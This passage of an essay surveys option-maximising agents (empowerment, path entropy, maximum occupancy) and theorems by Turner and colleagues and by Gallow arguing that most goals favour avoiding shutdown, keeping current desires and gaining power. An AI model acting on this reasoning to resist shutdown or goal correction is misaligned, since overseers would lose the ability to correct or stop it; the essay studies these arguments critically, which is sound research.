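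Similarly, under maximum occupancy, every state has the same value if every state has the same actions and the same noise, and nothing can kill the agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues accept this, and their agent wanders at random in open space. It behaves in more interesting ways when it can starve, fall over or meet a predator, because these lead to states with only one action. So for both kinds of path entropy, much of what looks like a general preference for open futures depends on which states the modeller has marked as dead ends.

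### How far ahead to look

Each of these measures also needs a horizon or a discount rate. The robot that had to choose between the closet and the corridor overlooked the hall when its horizon was too short, but a horizon can also be too long. Suppose a corridor three squares long joins a study with 8 spots to stand on to a hall with 64. From any spot in either room, a robot can move in one step to any other spot in that room or to the nearest corridor square. In the corridor it moves one square at a time, and from either end square it can step to any spot in the adjoining room. It can always stay where it is. The table shows how many of the 75 positions the robot can reach.

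| Horizon | From the study | From the middle of the corridor | From the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 9 | 3 | 65 |
| 2 steps | 10 | 75 | 66 |
| 3 steps | 11 | 75 | 67 |
| 4 steps | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Nothing here is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of these numbers and ranks the places the same way. With a horizon of one step, the middle of the corridor has the lowest score in the building, so a robot that always moved to a neighbouring position with a higher score would never cross it from the study to the hall. With a horizon of two steps, the middle has the highest score, so the same robot would walk there from either room and stay, without using any of the things it could easily reach.

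In four steps the robot can reach any position from any other, so all positions score the same and it has no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that every situation is equally good for them. Better sensors can have the same effect. If an agent could observe a complete record of its own past actions, every sequence of actions would produce a different observation, and empowerment would again be the same everywhere.

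A measure with a short horizon can also miss an agent's death. If a robot looks only five steps ahead, and entering a room will make its power fail after six, it will score the room as if it were safe. Programmers can't always solve this by extending the horizon, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* therefore estimates empowerment from a random sample of sequences. The maximum occupancy principle avoids a sharp cut-off by discounting later steps, but the discount rate still determines how much weight a distant disaster gets relative to variety now.

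### Ten similar options or two different ones

Even after choosing a horizon, someone has to decide when two futures are different enough to count separately. Suppose a robot can choose between a shelf with ten spots a millimetre apart and a floor with two spots a metre apart. Counting positions favours the shelf by ten to two, although most people would say the floor gives the robot more choice.

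Economists have studied this problem as a question about human freedom. They start from a list of possible options, and ask when one selection from the list gives a person at least as much freedom as another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that three plausible conditions leave only one answer, which they called the "naive principle" of counting the options. In outline, the conditions are:

1. Any two selections with a single option each give the same freedom, because neither gives any choice.
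2. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two selections doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Together, these conditions imply that freedom is measured by counting options. By the first condition, someone who can travel only by train has as much freedom as someone who can travel only in a red car. By the third, they remain equally free if both are also offered a blue car, so a choice between a train and a blue car gives as much freedom as a choice between a red car and a blue one. Repeating such steps shows that any two sets of options of the same size give equal freedom, and the second condition then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

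The result is flawed because its third condition ignores that a blue car adds less choice for someone who has a red car than for someone who has a train. In response, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared sets of options by their range as well as their number, and examined what to do when the two conflict. This works well for positions in a room, where distance has an obvious meaning, but it is harder to say how far a train is from a car.

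The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that counting ignores how good the options are. Three options that a person thinks dreadful would give as much freedom as three that they think excellent. Sen proposed including the person's preferences in the measure. But an option-maximising agent has no preferences apart from its wish for more options. If a programmer gave it other preferences, it would have another goal and would begin to resemble an agent of the derived kind.

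The philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom comes in amounts, and that we can measure it without first judging what each option is worth. To avoid listing options arbitrarily, he proposed dividing space and time into equal units and measuring actions by their physical extent. He also counted combinations of actions, since someone may be able to do either of two things but not both. A robot's map divided into equal squares gives a measure of roughly this kind. But physical size is a poor guide to importance. A keystroke that transfers a fortune counts as a tiny action unless the measure also includes everything that follows from it.

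Empowerment has its own partial remedy, which is noise. When observations are slightly unreliable, an agent can't tell neighbouring results apart, so they no longer count as fully separate. If the robot's position sensor is typically wrong by about a centimetre, the ten spots on the shelf together provide less than a fifth of a bit of empowerment, while the two on the floor provide a whole bit. But if the error is only a hundredth of a millimetre, the shelf provides 3.3 bits, so a better sensor would lead the robot to give up a real choice for a trivial one.

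In continuous space without noise, there would be infinitely many distinguishable positions. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on using empowerment to make mobile robots safer, solves this by adding a small amount of artificial noise. The paper argues that the amount doesn't affect which states score highest. That holds when the noise is small compared with the distance between outcomes, but the ranking can change when it isn't, as the shelf example shows.

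Noise also doesn't help when trivial options are easy to tell apart, as a red car and a blue car are. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to achieve it, and a robot decides which of two control panels will work. The first panel has seven switches that do nothing towards any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. The second panel lets the person achieve whichever goal they have, at any of the three steps. Including the case in which they do nothing, that makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible sequences, or about 3.7 bits. A robot maximizing the person's empowerment would therefore choose the panel with the useless switches.

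Empowerment still has some value as a guide despite such cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was somebody's possible goal, so that no option was trivial. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by how reliably a person could achieve the various goals. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.58, which means the two measures put a pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time. But the second measure requires a list of possible goals, and somebody has to decide, for example, whether wanting a red car and wanting a blue car are one goal or two.

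All this weakens the argument that an option-maximising agent would seek resources. Twenty light switches have about a million settings, which is 20 bits. Enough money to buy any one of a thousand useful things gives about 10 bits. An agent that counted both in the same way would prefer the switches. If it looked far enough ahead, it might still seek money, as the argument predicts, but it could spend the money on more switches, for the sake of options that nobody else would recognise as valuable.

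The derived version avoids part of this problem, because an agent's goal determines which differences matter to it. A robot that wants to reach the station by noon is indifferent to the colour of the car. The problem returns when we ask which action is best for most goals. In the room with two exits and a pit, the pit was one of the seven places where the robot could settle, so jumping in was best for only one goal in seven. Now suppose the robot can choose among ten landing places in the pit, and we count each separately. The pit then contains ten of the sixteen places, so jumping in is best for most goals. POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues use, averages over many reward functions instead of counting options, but the average still depends on which states the model treats as different and how likely each is to be rewarding.

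## What do machines built to maximise their options do?

Researchers have built option-maximising agents with each of the main formulas: empowerment, causal path entropy and maximum occupancy. Nearly all of these agents exist only in simulations of small worlds, and they test only the direct version of the argument. Where a simulation includes death, the agents usually avoid it, though largely because the programmer has defined death as a state without options. They also use food and building blocks. It is harder to tell whether they would amass resources, because the simulations contain so few.

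### Mazes, pendulums and discs

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 with an agent in a maze that held nothing to kill it and nothing to collect. In 2011 Jung, Polani and Stone used the measure on simulated pendulums. Their program learned how a pendulum moves, then calculated empowerment from what it had learned. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv applied empowerment to the computer games Sokoban and Pac-Man.

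In 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer used causal path entropy in four simulations. One was of the particle that moves to the middle of its box, and another was of a cart with a pole hanging below it. The force made the cart swing the pole upright and keep it there, because from that position the cart can easily send the pole to any other angle. Spinning the pole would also take it through many angles, but always in the same direction, so the paths would vary less.

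The other two simulations imitate intelligence tests for animals. In one, a small disc sits in a tube too narrow for a large disc, and a second small disc lies outside. The force drives the large disc into the second small disc, which enters the tube and knocks the first one free. Path entropy includes the movements of all the discs, so a disc that can move adds more to it than one stuck in a tube. In the other test, two discs in separate compartments pull on the two ends of a string and bring a third disc within reach.

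None of the four simulations includes death, so they cannot show that an agent would avoid it. The disc that frees another disc rearranges its surroundings, which is some evidence that an agent would seek resources. But the results depended on the set-up. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag in the string puzzle so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. People who design puzzles for elephants do something similar, but one solved puzzle doesn't show how often the force would succeed with other weights. Wissner-Gross and Freer also report that interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For the cart, the horizon had to exceed the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

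### How programmers represent death

Later simulations do include death. It is a state that scores zero, either because commands no longer move the agent or because the agent can only "stay".

The equations of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues make it possible to work out how strongly an agent will avoid such a state. If only the variety of actions counts, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the value of the state that the action leads to. Suppose an agent stands next to a pit and has nine actions. One takes it into the pit, where V is zero. The others take it to open ground, where nothing can kill it and it will always have nine actions. On open ground V is ln 9 / (1 − γ), which gives these results:

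| Discount rate γ | Chance of stepping into the pit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 73 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 52,489 |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 3.1 billion |

The agent always has some chance of stepping into the fatal pit, because its score rewards varied behaviour, but it almost never does so unless it discounts the future steeply. If a dead agent could still choose among nine actions that had no effect, the chance of stepping into the pit would be one in nine at every discount rate.

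An option-maximising agent will avoid a state that the programmer has given a score of zero, and nobody needs a simulation to show this. Simulations can show whether the agent finds a way to stay alive when the danger is many steps away and nobody has told it what to do, and what it will risk for the sake of variety.

### Food, a cat and a dancing pole

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put a maximum occupancy agent in a four-room building with a little food in a corner of each room. The agent lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it had none left. In one set of runs, it could store 100 units and gained 10 each time it visited the food. It filled its store, then made long trips through all four rooms. When its energy was low, it headed almost straight for food. An agent that moved at random starved before it had explored much of the building, and one programmed to collect food spent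 most of its time beside a single source.

The food collector sometimes acted at random, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose how often it did so to make it survive as long as the maximum occupancy agent. This comparison therefore doesn't show that option-maximising agents live longer. The two agents differed in what they did while they were alive.

In a second task the agent is a mouse, with one source of food and a home that a cat cannot enter. The mouse dies if the cat lands on its square. The mouse often led the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded, and it went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. When it had plenty of energy it ran from the cat, but when it was close to starving it risked capture to reach the food. For comparison, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained another mouse to maximise a reward of one point for every step it stayed alive. This mouse also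 lured the cat away, so the behaviour is not unique to option-maximising agents, but it went clockwise about 90% of the time.

The two kinds of agent differ most when they balance a pole on a cart. An agent dies if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The agent that earned points for survival kept the pole nearly upright, as far from death as possible. The maximum occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side across much of the permitted range, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing.

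In another version, the cart's controls sometimes failed on the right half of the track. An agent that was also rewarded for unpredictable results (β above zero) spent more time there as β rose, which could shorten its life considerably. An agent that keeps its options open in this sense avoids death, but accepts a higher risk of it for a more varied life.

The method also works for a body too complicated for exact calculation. A simulated four-legged robot, which dies if its torso touches the ground, learned to stand, walk, jump and spin without any reward for doing so. When it could also starve, it went directly to a distant source of food and then wandered off in various directions.

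These agents gathered food, but only to refill their energy stores. The stores had a fixed capacity, and in the cat-and-mouse task a single visit to the food filled them, so an agent that would otherwise have hoarded food without limit could not do so.

### Building with blocks

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* provides the best evidence that an option-maximising agent will reshape its surroundings. Its simulations resemble the computer game Minecraft. An agent moves through a world of earth blocks and can carry one block at a time. Each turn it can move in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block in one of six directions, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. For each possible action, the program simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counts the different places where the agent would end up. The agent then takes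 the action with the highest count. Only the agent's own position counts, so holding a block does not in itself raise the count.

Three agents with different bodies started on the earth floor of a small shaft and had 1,000 turns each.

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the floor and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels.
- An agent that could fly dug out the middle of the shaft and destroyed the blocks, which were only in its way.
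- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of any hole it dug.

The staircases support the argument's step from keeping options open to seeking resources. The climbing agent collected blocks because they gave it more places to go, though nobody had told it that blocks were valuable. The flying agent was scored the same way and had the same blocks, but it treated them as rubbish. What counts as a resource therefore depends on what an agent's body can do with it. Each agent's score also ignored other agents, so the world it built usually gave agents with other bodies fewer places to go than it gave the builder.

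The climbing agent then faced lava, which kills an agent on any neighbouring block. When a stream of lava cut it off from most of its world, it usually fetched a block, placed it over the stream and walked across. It chose each action based on how many places it could reach within 15 steps, without planning the whole bridge in advance. Holding a block increased that number, and so did placing the block over the lava.

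In a harder test, lava spread across the surface every five turns. None of the agents died in about 50 trials. They usually survived on a small island of blocks, in a tunnel with a sealed roof, or behind a dam and a trench. This result goes beyond what the definition of death guarantees, because the program contained no instructions about islands, tunnels or dams. But the program did contain a perfect model of the world, so the agents never had to discover that lava was dangerous. A robot in a real building would have to learn what could destroy it, preferably by some means other than trial and error.

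### Where the agents do badly

Some of the agents that survived did almost nothing afterwards. An agent on a one-block island might just stand there. The agent that couldn't climb still counted every place it could reach by digging, although it never dug. Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent in a good position can keep a high score without using any of its options. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an empowerment agent with a five-step horizon in the four rooms, it moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

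The agents were also slow to react to danger. In the spreading-lava test, the lava would eventually have covered the whole surface, but it had little effect on what the agents did at first, when it blocked only a few of the places within reach. They responded once it began to limit their movements. They still had enough time, but might not have if the danger had been faster.

A longer horizon would require more computation, and the block-world program already tried only 1,000 of some 15 quadrillion possible sequences at a time. If one sequence in a thousand leads to a place, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing it, so the agent may overlook a narrow way out. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv reduced the computation differently, by keeping the short sequences that added most to empowerment and joining them into longer ones. Random sampling can unexpectedly help, though, since errors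 in the count sometimes move an agent that would otherwise stay put because every move appears to lead somewhere slightly worse.

Small changes in the formula also matter. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it moved at random whatever it tried to do. An agent with β above zero could spend much of its time there, but it spent less when it gave more weight to the future, because it couldn't reliably get food while moving at random.

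### Does the same drive explain intelligence?

Wissner-Gross and Freer went well beyond their four simulations in suggesting that causal entropic forces might be the basis for a "general – and potentially universal –" model of adaptive behaviour, in which agents compete for future histories much as living things compete for material resources. Wissner-Gross also founded a start-up, Entropica, whose promotional video showed its software balancing, using tools, commanding ships and trading stocks.

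The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised these claims in *The New Yorker* in May 2013. They objected that the physics was invented, since real particles don't move to keep their futures open. They also argued that a few hand-picked toy problems couldn't support a theory of intelligence, and that the theory didn't explain how to make such a system do what its programmer intended.

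The science writer Philip Ball first defended the paper, then partly changed his mind. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) argued that physicists often ask what would happen under an imaginary law, and that the paper was a reasonable example. After watching the Entropica video, however, he thought it "rather over the top". He asked whether the software had really made money or had only done well in a simple simulation of a stock market. The video didn't settle this question, which matters here because the stock trading was the only one of these demonstrations that involved money.

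Ball also quotes a reply from Davis, who attributed part of the disagreement to their different fields. In Davis's view, physicists may like a single equation that produces something resembling intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want a theory that explains or computes a lot, and care little whether it is simple.

Davis's standard is the right one for a claim to explain intelligence, and the simulations don't meet it. Many different rules can make a cart balance a pole, including one that gives a point for every step without a fall, so balancing is poor evidence for any one of them. The option measures also lead to different behaviour, since agents that maximise empowerment or causal path entropy hold the pole upright, while maximum occupancy agents swing it about. Anyone who claims that keeping options open is the general principle behind intelligent behaviour therefore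 has to say which version they mean. Kappen's objection that the 2013 formula gives no force in the simplest cases adds to the difficulty.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* extends the 2013 idea to groups. Eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four possible futures and the other to one, but the agents don't know which is which. The model assigns each agent at random to one of the five futures and averages over the two possible arrangements of the doors. All eight agents then choose the same door about 17% of the time, compared with less than 1% if each had tossed a coin. They stay together even more if all the futures behind a door may be dead ends. Fish and people also tend to stay in groups, which matches the model. But its agents don't maximise anything themselves. The model assumes that evolution has given them social habits that tend to maximise path entropy,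 and a match with how fish behave doesn't establish that the habits arose this way.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues claim more modestly that occupying as many future paths as possible is "a major goal of intelligence". Their agents do more than the discs of 2013, though the researchers acknowledge that the interesting behaviour depends on energy limits and deadly states.

### Staying alive as a constraint

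Kiefer sees that dependence as the central problem. He objects that death should attract an agent that maximises entropy, and concludes that lifelike behaviour requires a constraint that the agent go on existing as something separate from its surroundings. Active inference, another theory of behaviour, makes such a constraint explicit. An active inference agent seeks situations it is programmed to prefer, which usually include being alive, and tries to reduce its uncertainty about the world. In maximum occupancy, the constraint is implicit in how the programmer describes actions and death.

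Kiefer's point weakens the direct version of the argument less than it may seem to. A smashed robot can't choose anything, so a programmer who leaves a dead agent with only one action is describing robots correctly. But an agent will act on that fact only if it has been programmed with it or has learned it.

Kiefer also doubted that maximum occupancy agents would do as well in less predictable surroundings, where caution matters more. The 2024 agents could observe everything relevant to their survival, but those in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* cannot. They live on a grid of 25 squares, where food comes and goes at random in two opposite corners. An agent can tell whether there is food in a corner only by going there. It can store 30 units of energy, uses one at each step and gains 15 from a meal.

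The maximum occupancy agent survived reasonably well under the uncertainty. It roamed over the grid when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. It travelled between the two corners 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active inference agent that lived about as long. The active inference agent has a more direct preference for staying alive. When the experimenters made its choices less random, it settled beside one source of food and outlived the maximum occupancy agent.

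An empowerment agent in the same world also stayed near one corner. It looked only five moves ahead and the other corner was eight moves away, so it couldn't take the second source of food into account. Looking ten moves ahead would have meant checking nearly ten million sequences, which the experimenters judged to be too much computation.

The experiment resolves Kiefer's doubt about unpredictable surroundings, at least for a very small world. It doesn't address his point about death, because the experimenters again set the value of starvation to zero by hand. They accept that this plays much the same role in their agent as an explicit preference for survival does in active inference.

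## Why would an agent with some other goal keep its options open?

In the derived version of the argument, nobody has programmed the agent to keep its options open, so the argument has to show that keeping them open would help with most goals.

### The best of several outcomes

If we know nothing about an agent's goal, we can represent our ignorance by giving each outcome a random value between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. These values behave like the random scores in Beal and Smith's chess program: a single outcome is worth 1/2 on average, and the better of two is worth 2/3. With *n* outcomes, the best is worth

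n / (n + 1)

If *n* values are chosen at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length. The highest value is therefore, on average, 1/(*n* + 1) below 1.

The gain from each extra outcome shrinks quickly. Going from one outcome to two adds 1/6 to the average, but going from nine to ten adds only 1/110. An agent that already has many options may therefore have little reason to give anything up for another.

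Jumping into the pit was best for one goal in seven, because the robot could settle in seven places. Similarly, if an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states and one of them is being switched off, shutdown is best for one goal in ten. This holds even if the values are unevenly spread. If we take any ten different numbers and assign them to the ten states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest number in a tenth of the arrangements.

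### Options as patterns of visits

Most agents pass through other states on the way to an outcome, and those states may give rewards too. Turner and colleagues therefore define options by all the states a policy takes the agent through. For each policy, they calculate a visit distribution by adding up the agent's visits to each state, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards.

For the robot in the room with two exits and a pit, three of these distributions look like this when γ is 0.9:

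| Policy | Room | Corridor | Final state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the closet and stay in the first spot | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Go to the hall and stay in the first corner | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Jump into the pit | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

We calculate a policy's total reward by multiplying its weighted visits to each state by that state's reward and adding the results. If the closet spot has a reward of 4 and the hall corner has a reward of 6, the totals are 36 and 48.6, as before. Every policy has the same total number of weighted visits, so policies differ only in how they divide those visits among the states.

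The options at a state are then all the visit distributions that the agent can produce from there. The pit has one option, and the first spot in the closet has three, because the robot can stay there, move to the second spot and stay, or alternate between the two forever. Counting paths gave the closet an enormous number of options over a year, but there are only three here because a policy always takes the same action in the same state.

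Alternating between two spots is never better than staying in the one that gives more reward, so no reward function makes alternating the only best policy. Turner and colleagues can leave such options out of their comparisons, which removes some trivial ones, but two spots that hardly differ still count as separate options.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues measure how useful a state is for achieving goals in general:

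POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state *s* now, and V*(s, γ) is the most the agent could earn from now on, including R(s). The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step. POWER is therefore the average reward per step an agent could earn from the next step onwards, if it knew its goal and pursued it perfectly.

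Three states from their main example show how this works, again with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

- In the shutdown state, the agent can only stay. Its POWER is 1/2, the average value of a single outcome.
- In another state, the agent can stay or step to a neighbouring state that sends it straight back. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.
- In the best-connected of the three, the agent can stay or step to a neighbouring state and stay there instead. Its POWER is 2/3, the average value of the better of two outcomes.

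The state with a POWER of 0.59 also gives the agent access to two places, but if the neighbouring one is better, the agent can be there only every other step.

If the agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount rate. When γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So for an agent that gives a lot of weight to the distant future, only steps that are hard to undo, such as falling into a pit, change POWER substantially.

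POWER also reflects how freely an agent can combine successive choices, which empowerment can miss. For example, two restaurants might each serve two starters and two main courses, but one lets diners combine them freely while the other serves each starter with a different fixed main course. Empowerment is 1 bit in both restaurants, whether we look one course ahead or two, because it depends only on what the diner could have at the end of that period. POWER is higher in the first restaurant because diners can always have both their favourite starter and their favourite main course. Turner and colleagues use an abstract example with the same structure.

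A weakness of POWER is that it assumes the agent knows what to do. Some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that a person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that counts only the policies an agent can find, so that an agent can gain power just by learning. They illustrate it with a world of five terminal states, two of which the agent can reach only by taking one specific action out of an astronomical number. If rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random earns 1/2 on average. This rises to 3/4 once it can find three of the terminal states, and to 5/6 once it can find all five.

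### What "most goals" means

All these numbers depend on how likely we think each reward function is. If we knew that an agent earned rewards only in the shutdown state, shutdown would have the highest POWER. To avoid choosing these probabilities, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with rearranged versions of itself.

Suppose we give the robot's closet its own corridor, so that both exits from the room lead through a corridor. If we swap the two corridors, and swap the two closet spots with the first two corners of the hall, every visit distribution on the left turns into one on the right. In the theorems' terms, the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left. The right also has options that use the other two corners.

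If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, the same swap makes going right strictly better. The robot can now earn at least as much on the right as it used to earn on the left, and on the left it can earn only what the first two corners used to offer, which was less. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right.

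The simplest case is a reward function that gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in all others. With the extra corridor there are ten states, and so ten places to put the reward. The robot does best by going right in five of these cases, left in three and into the pit in one. In the tenth, the reward is in the starting room and the robot's next move makes no difference. The swap turns each of the three cases that favour going left into one of the five that favour going right.

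"Most reward functions" has an exact meaning here. The rewards in any reward function can be rearranged among the states to make other reward functions. Going right is better for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many of its arrangements strictly favour the right as strictly favour the left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the right can't lose. The method doesn't assume that rewards are evenly spread or unrelated to each other. But it counts every arrangement equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be much more likely to specify some arrangements than others.

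Their Proposition 6.9 applies this reasoning to a choice between two actions. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, and the agent can't reach the same states in some other way, then the action with more options tends to lead to more POWER and is optimal for most reward functions. This holds at every discount rate. The proposition comes closest to proving premise 1 in the derived version, that the agent prefers situations with more options.

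The same proposition can predict harmless behaviour. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to smash it straight away, because breaking it would remove options.

But the conditions are hard to meet. They fail even in the original layout, where the closet opens directly off the room, because the robot reaches the hall one step later than the closet and swapping states can't remove that delay. In fact, if γ is close to 0 and rewards are evenly spread, going to the closet is best slightly more often than going to the hall.

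### Why most goals favour avoiding shutdown

Delays don't matter to an agent that cares only about its average reward per step over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues treat this as the case where the discount factor γ equals 1. Only the agent's final situation matters in this case, and many more environments satisfy the conditions.

Their Corollary 6.14 applies when the agent could settle permanently in more than one state. For any one of those states, ending up elsewhere is optimal for at least as many reward functions as ending up there, counting rearrangements as before. If there are three or more such states, then for some reward functions, ending up elsewhere is optimal under more of the rearrangements than ending up there.

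The corollary applies to ordinary places as well as to shutdown. It implies, for example, that most goals won't lead a robot to stay in the middle of a room for ever, though the robot might still cross the middle on its way somewhere else. But shutdown is a terminal state, which an agent can't leave, so an agent whose best policy ends anywhere else must never enter it. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average reward will tend to avoid being shut down.

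They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player and kill on contact. They keep the rules but discard the usual score, so the player's goal might be anything, such as standing in a particular corner. In the position they describe, going left kills the player immediately, while other directions lead to thousands of places or cycles where the player could end up. Therefore, going left is not the best move for most reward functions.

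However, this shows only that the player tends to avoid dying immediately. In this version of the game, the "game over" state shows the final position of everything in the maze, so dying in different places leads to different terminal states. For some goals, the best terminal state is one the player can reach only by surviving for now and dying later.

### The limits of the theorems

The theorems apply to worlds with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. Most real tasks hide some information from the agent, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the argument to many agents that are not optimal. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* questions how much such theorems establish about the risks from real AI.

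The shutdown result also holds only for an agent that maximises average reward, and no agent that discounts the future does this exactly. POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER when γ is 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to relate an action's probability of being optimal at γ = 1 to its probability of being optimal when γ is slightly lower.

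Seeking POWER isn't always the best way to achieve a goal either. In one of their examples, an agent can go north, which leaves three places where it could settle, or north-east, which leaves only two of those three. If rewards are evenly spread, POWER is 3/4 to the north and 2/3 to the north-east. But going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because going north is a detour unless the agent wants to settle in the third place. An option-maximising agent that counted these places would always go north.

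The example shows how the theorems differ from the analogy with saving money. Someone who hasn't decided between university and a shop saves because they don't yet know what they will want. Each agent in the theorems already has a fixed goal, but we don't know what it is. "Most goals favour keeping options open" means that if we had to guess which way such an agent would go, we should often guess the direction with more options. The agent itself may be pursuing only one of those options and have no interest in the rest.

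None of the theorems is about gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also say that they don't yet formally understand when, or why, an agent that seeks POWER would take power away from others. They have therefore proved the original argument's claim about avoiding shutdown, under strong assumptions, but its claim about seeking money and influence is still a conjecture.

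### Take or Wait

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached part of the same conclusion by a different method in *Instrumental Divergence*. He used decision theory, the study of rational choice, to test Bostrom's claim that agents with a wide range of goals would pursue the same means.

Gallow's agent doesn't collect rewards step by step. It has desires about whole histories of the world, from the beginning of time to the end, and a number represents how well each history satisfies them. Since a history continues after the agent's death, the agent can want things that happen when it is no longer there. Gallow samples the agent's desires at random, which involves three assumptions:

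1. On average, we expect every history to satisfy the agent equally well.
2. A history is as likely to be better than average by some amount as to be worse by the same amount.
3. Learning how much the agent values one history tells us nothing about how much it values another.

Gallow proves that for any two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This doesn't rule out convergence, because when there are three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be the best of all.

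One reason is that an agent with random desires is more likely to prefer actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a guaranteed result, while two others each have two equally likely results. The value of each of these two is the average of two random numbers, which tends to be less extreme than a single random number. If the values of the results follow a bell curve, the first action is best about 37% of the time, and each of the others about 32%. The first action is also the most likely to be the worst.

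This bias has limits. If one of three actions has so many possible results that its value is always close to average, it will still be the best whenever the other two are both below average, which happens a quarter of the time. Gallow proves that with *n* actions, each has at least a 1 in 2^(*n* − 1) chance of being chosen, provided that different actions never lead to the same history. For four actions, that minimum is 12.5%.

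The bias that matters most here appears in a game called Take or Wait. Each day the agent sees a new prize and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, and the agent gets the tenth if it turns down the first nine. How likely is it to wait on the first day?

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a series of choices, so Gallow considers two kinds of agent. A resolute chooser picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a different choice later looks better. Only one of the ten plans in this game is to take the first prize, so if all ten are equally likely to be best, the agent waits nine times out of ten.

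A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will choose on later days and takes that as given, rather than assuming it will follow its plan. In this game, it expects to end up with its favourite of the nine remaining prizes if it waits. It takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all the others, so it also waits nine times out of ten. Sophisticated and resolute choosers can behave differently in other games, and Gallow sees no reason to expect the bias to be equally strong for both. An agent that can bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, behaves like a resolute chooser.

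Take or Wait therefore supports premise 1 of the derived version without a Markov decision process. It again shows how the two versions differ. Gallow's agent waits until its favourite prize appears and then takes it, whereas an option-maximising agent that counted the prizes still available would turn down the first nine, whatever they were, and always end up with the tenth.

### Keeping the same goals

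Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's current desires, one of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals. Suppose an agent will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*. It could first change its desires so that it will certainly choose *a*, or it could keep its current desires and choose whichever prize it now prefers. If it cares only about the prizes, keeping its desires can't make it worse off and is better whenever it prefers *b*.

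The agent might also care about whether its desires change. It then compares one possible history, in which it changes and gets *a*, with the better of two others, in which it doesn't change and gets *a* or *b*. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two-thirds of the time. This bias comes from choosing the best of several outcomes, as the bias towards waiting does.

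*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. Once an agent has given up a goal, it no longer has that goal to pursue, so it is hard to identify a moment at which the agent acts irrationally. The objection is less convincing against Gallow's example, because his agent compares the possible histories before changing anything, using the desires it has at that time.

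### Why more choices may not mean survival

Gallow denies that a bias towards later choices amounts to a bias towards survival. In his counterexample, an agent playing Russian roulette can choose a safe option, which ends the game and guarantees its survival, or pull the trigger, with a one in six chance of dying. If it pulls the trigger and survives, it faces the same choice again.

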